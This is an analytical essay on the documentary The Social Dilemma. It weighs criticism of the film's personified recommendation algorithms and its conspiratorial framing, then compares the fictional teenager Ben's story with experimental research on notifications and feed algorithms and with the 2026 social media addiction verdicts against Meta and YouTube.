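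The film's interviews partly answer this criticism by identifying human culprits, though the dramatized scenes, which have the most memorable villains, leave them out. When a senator asks Harris who is responsible, he says the platforms. Sean Parker, Facebook's first president, says in an old clip that the inventors of social media understood that they were exploiting human psychology, "and we did it anyway." Raicu, who strongly dislikes the AI characters, tells viewers to ignore them and listen to Parker.

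A defender could also say that the AIs are so much like executives that viewers will blame executives. This would help answer the complaint that the film leaves out the company, since nobody at the company has done anything if the three men are only software. But if the men stand for the company, the film is open to another complaint, that it shows a small group of men in a dark room secretly controlling a child.

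### A cabal in California

Kevin Roose of The New York Times, whom Kantrowitz quotes, could imagine a QAnon believer watching the film and swapping one conspiracy theory for another. QAnon's followers believe that a secret cabal controls the government and the media, and Roose suggested that after the film they would just place the cabal in California. Newton said the film had a "cartoon super villain view of the world" that mirrored right-wing theories about hidden elites. Robby Soave, in Reason, called the film paranoid for treating nearly everyone as a helpless puppet of Zuckerberg and Google's Sundar Pichai.

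Newton's phrase criticized both the control room and the belief that social networks are uniquely responsible for society's ills. He quoted a colleague, Adi Robertson, who pointed out that rumors spread on WhatsApp led to lynchings in India, even though WhatsApp has no algorithm deciding what people see. It therefore has no equivalent of the characters Kartheiser plays. People who had worked on the film told Newton that their approach was necessary to reach a broad audience, which he called a cop-out.

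Harris told Kantrowitz that the charge misrepresents the film. He said that no one in it claims ten insiders are maliciously plotting to bring out the worst in society, and that the insiders describe harm nobody foresaw. He allowed that there might be "some extra marketing" suggesting otherwise, and the Sundance Film Festival did advertise the premiere by announcing that "technology wizards have masterminded a new form of capitalism." Harris is mostly right about the interviews, though Parker's "we did it anyway" is an exception. Kantrowitz's reply was about the drama, in which the three characters appear on screen.

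Another problem with the drama supports Newton. The Extreme Center's vlogger, whose videos are supposed to be propaganda, warns Ben about people who "can control our minds, so that they can keep their secrets." Within the story, he is nearly right, because three figures in a hidden room are working on Ben's mind at that moment and chose the video. The writers may have intended the irony, but the drama still shows secret controllers to viewers inclined to believe in them.

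### The acting and the editing

Many reviewers just thought the fiction was bad. Steven Novella of The NESS, a skeptics' site, found it "forced and cheesy" and said it added no insight. Newton thought the ominous piano made it campy. *Does Social Media Poison Everything*, in Nautilus, called the dramatization "sometimes heavy-handed" but effective.

Critics disagree about whether the AI scenes or the family drama fails. Seven Days' *Social Media Show Their Dark Side in Documentary The Social Dilemma* praised the AI scenes as "amusingly surreal," compared them to an evil version of *Inside Out*, the Pixar film about the emotions in a girl's head, and called the family drama terrible. Peter and Riemer thought the family made the subject accessible and the AIs were the mistake. The *Inside Out* comparison is probably the best case for the AIs, since audiences had no trouble with that film's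 conceit. But everyone knows roughly what emotions are like, while few people know enough about recommendation algorithms to judge Kartheiser's portrayal of one.

Coombe went on to co-edit *The AI Doc* (2026). In Den of Geek's *The AI Doc Dreams of Making a Better Future*, producer Daniel Kwan credits *The Social Dilemma* with drawing him to the subject. In Art of the Cut's interview *The AI Doc*, Coombe and his co-editor, Daysha Broadway, describe making a technical subject watchable with handmade stop-motion animation and with the director, Daniel Roher, an anxious expectant father who stands in for the audience. The film's human face is therefore Roher, a person trying to understand AI.

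A more serious accusation is that Orlowski manipulates his viewers while warning them about manipulation. Techdirt's *The Social Dilemma Manipulates You With Misinformation* makes the accusation in its headline, and Loeb considers the filmmaking as manipulative as the platforms. Henderson gives the best example. At a conference in the film, a man tells Harris that newspapers and television also played on people's weaknesses. The film gives credentials for its critics of social media but doesn't identify this man. Henderson recognized him as Kevin Murphy, a prize-winning University of Chicago economist, and had to pause and rewind to find the name card. Harris himself gave another example when he told Kantrowitz that the film left out a passage on deepfakes (realistic fabricated media) that had originally come before his line about "checkmate on humanity."

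The AI characters are a fairly honest device compared with these. Viewers can see that Kartheiser is acting, even if they aren't sure what he is playing, so they can discount the scene, but they can't make allowances for the credentials of an economist they don't know is there.

### The hologram and the ending

The control room scenes reverse reality by giving the software bodies, faces and jokes while showing the boy, Ben, as a hologram. This is a clever way to depict the platform's side, because the software has only lifeless data about him. It also makes the AIs' cheerfulness easier to understand, since they aren't looking at a person when they prod him.

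Harris's name for the avatar is less helpful. In the film he calls it a "voodoo doll-like model of us," and on Wiblin's podcast he speaks of "voodoo dolls or predictive models" as if they were the same. But sticking a pin in a voodoo doll is supposed to hurt the victim, while a predictive model only estimates what someone will do. A platform can use those estimates to choose what to show users, and what they see does influence them, but they can ignore it. In the drama the AIs prod the hologram and Ben usually responds, which makes prediction look like control.

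The film undoes the reversal at the end. After Ben's arrest, the three AIs start talking over each other, and what Raicu calls a glitch begins. Jaron Lanier, a computer scientist and critic of social media, describes a Silicon Valley theory in which users are interchangeable neurons in a giant brain and no single one matters. Later, the AIs merge and the hologram becomes a human Ben. The console goes quiet, Lanier speaks briefly again, and the merged AI sighs and says "Hello."

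Curtis had said that the algorithm doesn't know it is interacting with people, but in the ending it apparently finds out. This is the most anthropomorphic moment in the film, more so than the gloating, because few behaviors are more human than recognizing another person. The ending is also open to the strongest form of Peter and Riemer's objection, since the software seems to change by itself.

The scene can be read more kindly, as an expression of hope. Around it, Harris says that "we can demand that these products be designed humanely," and a humane product would presumably treat Ben as more than a hologram. But people have to act on that demand, and the scene shows the machine having a change of heart without any engineer, executive or regulator walking into the control room to switch off the console or rewrite the objective.

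## Ben's story compared with research on real users

Ben's story assumes that a well-chosen notification can break his resolve to stay off his phone, and that recommendations can then lead an ordinary teenager to attend a political rally and be detained by riot police. Either claim could be true without the other, and there is much less evidence about notifications.

### Whether one notification could do it

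Growth AI gives the notification about Ana a 92.3% chance of bringing Ben back. Even if that number were right, it wouldn't measure the notification's effect. Ben usually struggles to put his phone down, and partway through a week without it, he might have picked it up that evening anyway. If there was already an 80% chance of that, the notification added only about 12 percentage points. To measure the effect, a company would have to take many users who had sworn off their phones, send the painful news to a random half, send the others nothing, and compare how many in each group came back. Outside researchers can't send messages through someone else's app, and they would struggle to justify upsetting teenagers on purpose.

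They can ask people to turn notifications off, though. *Student programming behavior with and without phone notification suppression* (2026) reviews earlier research of this kind. In one experiment, people who went 24 hours without notifications felt more productive but also more anxious. Other researchers found that muting a phone doesn't always reduce its use and may lead people to check it more, especially if they worry about missing something important. Ben sounds a lot like those people. If he is already wondering what Ana is doing, he may check his phone without a notification from Growth AI.

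*A Notification Based Nudge for Handling Excessive Smartphone Use* (2025) describes an attempt to reduce phone use, the opposite of what the AIs do, by sending people notifications about how much they had been using their apps. Participants averaged about 41.5 hours on their phones in the week before the notifications, 39 hours in the week with them and 42.5 hours in the week after. The design is not strong, since an exam or a holiday could easily change one week's total by that much. Taken at face value, the result means that notifications can change phone use, but only by about 6%, and only while they keep coming. The Facebook experiment that Narayanan cites, in which extra notifications eventually lowered engagement, is another reason to doubt that companies can bring people back at will.

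The scene is still believable. Most people have opened an app because of a single message, and news about an ex is especially tempting. But none of this research measured whether a message chosen for a particular person can end their attempt to quit, as it does in the film.

### What the juries found in 2026

Courts have considered harm to individual users more directly. In March 2026, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube liable for harming a 20-year-old woman known in court as Kaley, who had started using YouTube at six and Instagram at nine. Huamani and Ortutay (2026) report in *Instagram and YouTube found liable in landmark social media addiction trial* that her lawyers blamed design features including endless feeds, autoplay and notifications. TikTok and Snap settled before the trial.

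The Superior Court of California's *Verdict Form — Meta* (2026) shows that the jurors found Meta negligent in the design or operation of Instagram and found that it had failed to warn adequately of the danger. Each failing was a "substantial factor" in causing Kaley harm, they decided. The jury also answered yes to every question about YouTube. According to Good Morning America, the vote on each question was ten to two, and the jurors assigned 70% of the damages to Meta and 30% to YouTube. The damages totaled $6 million, half of it punitive.

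In June, the trial judge, Carolyn Kuhl, refused to order a new trial. GMA Network's *Google and Meta denied new US trial* quotes Kuhl's finding of "substantial evidence that Plaintiff was harmed by the design features of Instagram." Kuhl also rejected the companies' argument that these design choices were covered by Section 230, the federal law that generally protects platforms from liability for what their users post. Meta and YouTube filed notices of appeal in July and will present their arguments in later filings, according to ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026). A higher court could still overturn the verdict.

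A second Los Angeles trial, over the claims of two teenagers, ended without a verdict. Claims Journal's *Meta Settles With Teen During Trial Testing Claims Social Media Caused Depression* (2026) reports that TikTok and YouTube had already settled with both teenagers and that Meta settled with the second after jury selection began. Snap then settled too, ending the trial before jury selection finished, according to Law360's *Snap Inks 11th Hour Deals Ending Social Media Harm Trial*.

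In New Mexico's consumer protection case against Meta, a jury in March ordered the company to pay $375 million for misleading people about how safe its apps were and putting young users at risk of sexual exploitation and damage to their mental health, according to MediaPost's *Meta Found Liable For Violating New Mexico Consumer Protection Law* (2026). Law360's *Meta Owes Another $567M To Address Harm To NM Kids* reports that a judge later added $567 million and required Meta to protect its youngest users. A separate $25 billion penalty in the same state, which Meta says it will appeal, concerns privacy and hate speech. In August, Meta ended another trial by agreeing to pay $17 billion to settle the claims of 47 states, according to PBS News' *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (2026). The size of that settlement suggests Meta thought it might lose, but a settlement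 isn't a finding that anyone was harmed.

The jurors found that Meta's negligence was a substantial factor in Kaley's harm. Meta blamed her turbulent home life, and the jurors could have agreed that it mattered a great deal and still reached the same verdict. They didn't have to say which feature harmed her, so notifications may have contributed a lot or hardly at all. Ten of the twelve jurors agreed on the verdict, but neither the verdict nor the vote measures how much harm Instagram does. However, the jurors heard a month of evidence about Kaley's life, including her own testimony. An experiment on thousands of people can't show what happened to her, because it measures average effects.

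The court also told the jurors to disregard the content of the posts and videos Kaley saw. The verdict therefore lends some support to the part of Ben's story in which he can't leave his phone alone, but it has no bearing on whether the Extreme Center's videos could change his politics.

### From the feed to the rally

*Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) came closest to testing what happens to Ben once he starts watching. The researchers built a website that imitated YouTube and filled it with real YouTube videos about gun control or the minimum wage. Participants saw a starting video and then picked the next one from four recommendations, up to five videos in total. For some participants, three of the four recommendations took the same side as the video they had just watched. The others got two from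 each side. The researchers surveyed everyone about a week before the session and again right after it. The four experiments had 8,883 participants, who watched for 23 minutes on average.

The slanted recommendations changed what people watched. Conservatives who got them chose liberal videos 12 percentage points less often than conservatives who got balanced recommendations. But people's opinions barely changed. In the three experiments that used this design, most effects on policy views were indistinguishable from zero, and the two exceptions were shifts of 0.03 and 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1.

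The fourth experiment was closer to the film, in which Ben's videos soon turn into propaganda. Liu and colleagues assigned people to sequences of videos that either stayed equally extreme or became more extreme, and again found little effect. They had to construct the escalating sequences themselves, because the recommendations they had collected from YouTube didn't escalate, and extreme videos tended to lead to slightly milder ones.

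The starting video mattered more. Among people with moderate views, whether they ended up liberal or conservative depended partly on which side's video they saw first. This effect was two or three times the smallest effect of slanted recommendations that the experiments could reliably detect. The researchers treat the starting video as separate from the algorithm, which makes sense because they assigned it at random. But on Ben's phone, the AIs also choose the first Extreme Center video. If the experiments are a good guide, that choice may influence his views more than all the later recommendations.

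In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?* (2023), Andrew Guess and colleagues reported an experiment they ran with Meta around the 2020 US election. For three months, they gave some Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed instead of the usual ranked one. These users spent less time on the platforms and saw a different mix of political content, but their political attitudes didn't detectably change. Chhandak Bagchi and colleagues objected in 2024 that Meta had taken emergency measures against misinformation during part of the experiment. The ranked feed may therefore have shown less misinformation than usual, which would have made any harm from it harder to detect.

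In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) offer another explanation: turning an algorithm off doesn't undo what it has already done. In the summer of 2023, they randomly assigned 4,965 American users of X to a chronological or an algorithmic feed for seven weeks, without the company's cooperation. About a quarter had previously used the chronological feed. Switching these people to the algorithm moved their views on policy and current events 0.12 standard deviations to the right, enough to take someone from the middle of the group to about the 55th percentile. Switching the algorithm off had no significant effect on the views of people who were already using it.

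The likely reason is that people exposed to the algorithm began following conservative activists, whose posts also appear in a chronological feed. Gauthier and colleagues can't rule out that people who had chosen the chronological feed differed in some way the surveys missed. But their explanation fits Ben, who by the end has a favorite kind of vlogger and would presumably keep watching without the AIs' help. It also fits earlier experiments in which people left Facebook altogether. Leaving it in 2018 reduced political polarization, so his mother's approach might help Ben more than reordering his feed would.

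X's algorithm didn't make people dislike the other party more or change which party they identified with. This is a little surprising, because *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli et al., 2025) had found that Twitter's engagement-based ranking promoted angry posts and hostility toward the other side. The paper also found that users didn't prefer the political posts the ranking picked for them.

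Piccardi and colleagues tested posts of that kind in *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2024). During the 2024 presidential campaign, they used a language model to find posts on X that expressed partisan animosity or antidemocratic attitudes, and moved them up or down in the feeds of 1,256 people for ten days. Seeing more or fewer of these posts changed how people felt about the other party by about two points on a 100-point scale. An expert quoted by Science Media Centre Spain warned against generalizing too far from the size of this effect, because the participants' feeds were already full of politics and the election was at its most heated. Still, the experiment shows that the order of posts can affect how people feel about their opponents.

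Recommendations can influence what people watch, whom they follow and, to a small extent, what they think. Ben's change is far larger than any measured in these experiments, which did not track whether participants attended rallies.

### What the experiments could miss

An average effect can hide rare but severe harm. If recommendations turned one user in 100,000 into an extremist, Liu and colleagues' sample would have had about a one-in-twelve chance of including at least one such person, who would hardly have affected the average. *YouTube's extremist rabbit holes are deep but narrow*, by Paul, reports that about 247 million Americans regularly use YouTube. At that rate, nearly 2,500 of them would become extremists. The researchers whose work Paul reports similarly say that "even low levels of algorithmic amplification can have damaging consequences" across so many people and over time.

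The people most at risk may also be missing from the samples. The average participant in the X experiment was about 50 years old, and Ben is a teenager. Liu and colleagues understandably avoided subjects such as white nationalism for ethical reasons, so their participants considered the minimum wage rather than conspiracy theories like the ones Ben watches. People may be easier to persuade about subjects they have never thought about.

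The experiments were also short. Liu and colleagues point out that 23 minutes is long for persuasion research, where the typical participant gets less than two minutes of material, but it is very little compared with years of daily use. It is also hard to extrapolate from the seven weeks of data on X. If the effect repeated itself every seven weeks, it would reach about 0.9 standard deviations in a year, an enormous change. But it could just as well level off once people had found the accounts they liked.

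Another problem is that the people who make the videos also respond to the algorithm. If a platform rewards outrage, a vlogger has a reason to produce more of it, and everyone gets a more outrageous selection. Randomly giving some users a different feed can't reveal this, because both groups choose from what the same vloggers have made. A chronological feed on X, for example, is still full of posts that people wrote hoping the algorithm would promote them.

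Experiments that compare individuals can miss wider changes in society, because social media also affects people who don't use it. Newspapers and politicians may adapt to what spreads online, and then influence people who have never opened the app. Cassandra has no phone, but her brother Ben has stopped talking to the family. An experiment that compared the two would count her as unaffected by social media and underestimate its effect on the household. To measure such changes, researchers would need to compare whole towns or countries with different feeds, which is much harder to arrange than paying 5,000 people to change a setting.

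These gaps make it unreasonable to cite the small effects as proof that the film is wrong. They also don't show that the film is right, because an effect that nobody has been able to measure could be large or zero.

### What one invented boy can't show

The writers based Ben on stories about young men who had watched extreme videos and then joined extremist groups. Even if all those stories were accurate, they couldn't show how common Ben's path is, because nobody writes about boys who watched the same videos and lost interest. To estimate the risk, a researcher would have to start with everyone who saw the videos, not just those who joined extremist groups.

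The drama also doesn't show what would have happened to Ben with the same breakup and family but a different feed. By the time the Extreme Center reaches him, he has lost a girlfriend, broken a promise to his mother and stopped enjoying much of his ordinary life. Any of these might have led him to look for something to belong to. The writers know this and made him lonely on purpose, but in their plot the AIs play the decisive part in what happens next.

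Real viewers seek out more of what they watch than Ben does. Liu and colleagues describe research by Hosseinmardi and others, who tracked people's web browsing and found that they often reached political videos on YouTube through links on other sites. In another study of real browsing, Chen and others found that people who watched extreme channels tended to subscribe to them already. Neither result rules out the algorithm's influence, since it may have introduced those people to the channels. But a real Ben might have searched for the Extreme Center after hearing about it from a friend, and we can't tell from the film how much difference that would make.

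Even Ben's arrest is poor evidence of how radicalized he has become, because the police also detain his sister Cassandra, who came to the rally only to take him home.
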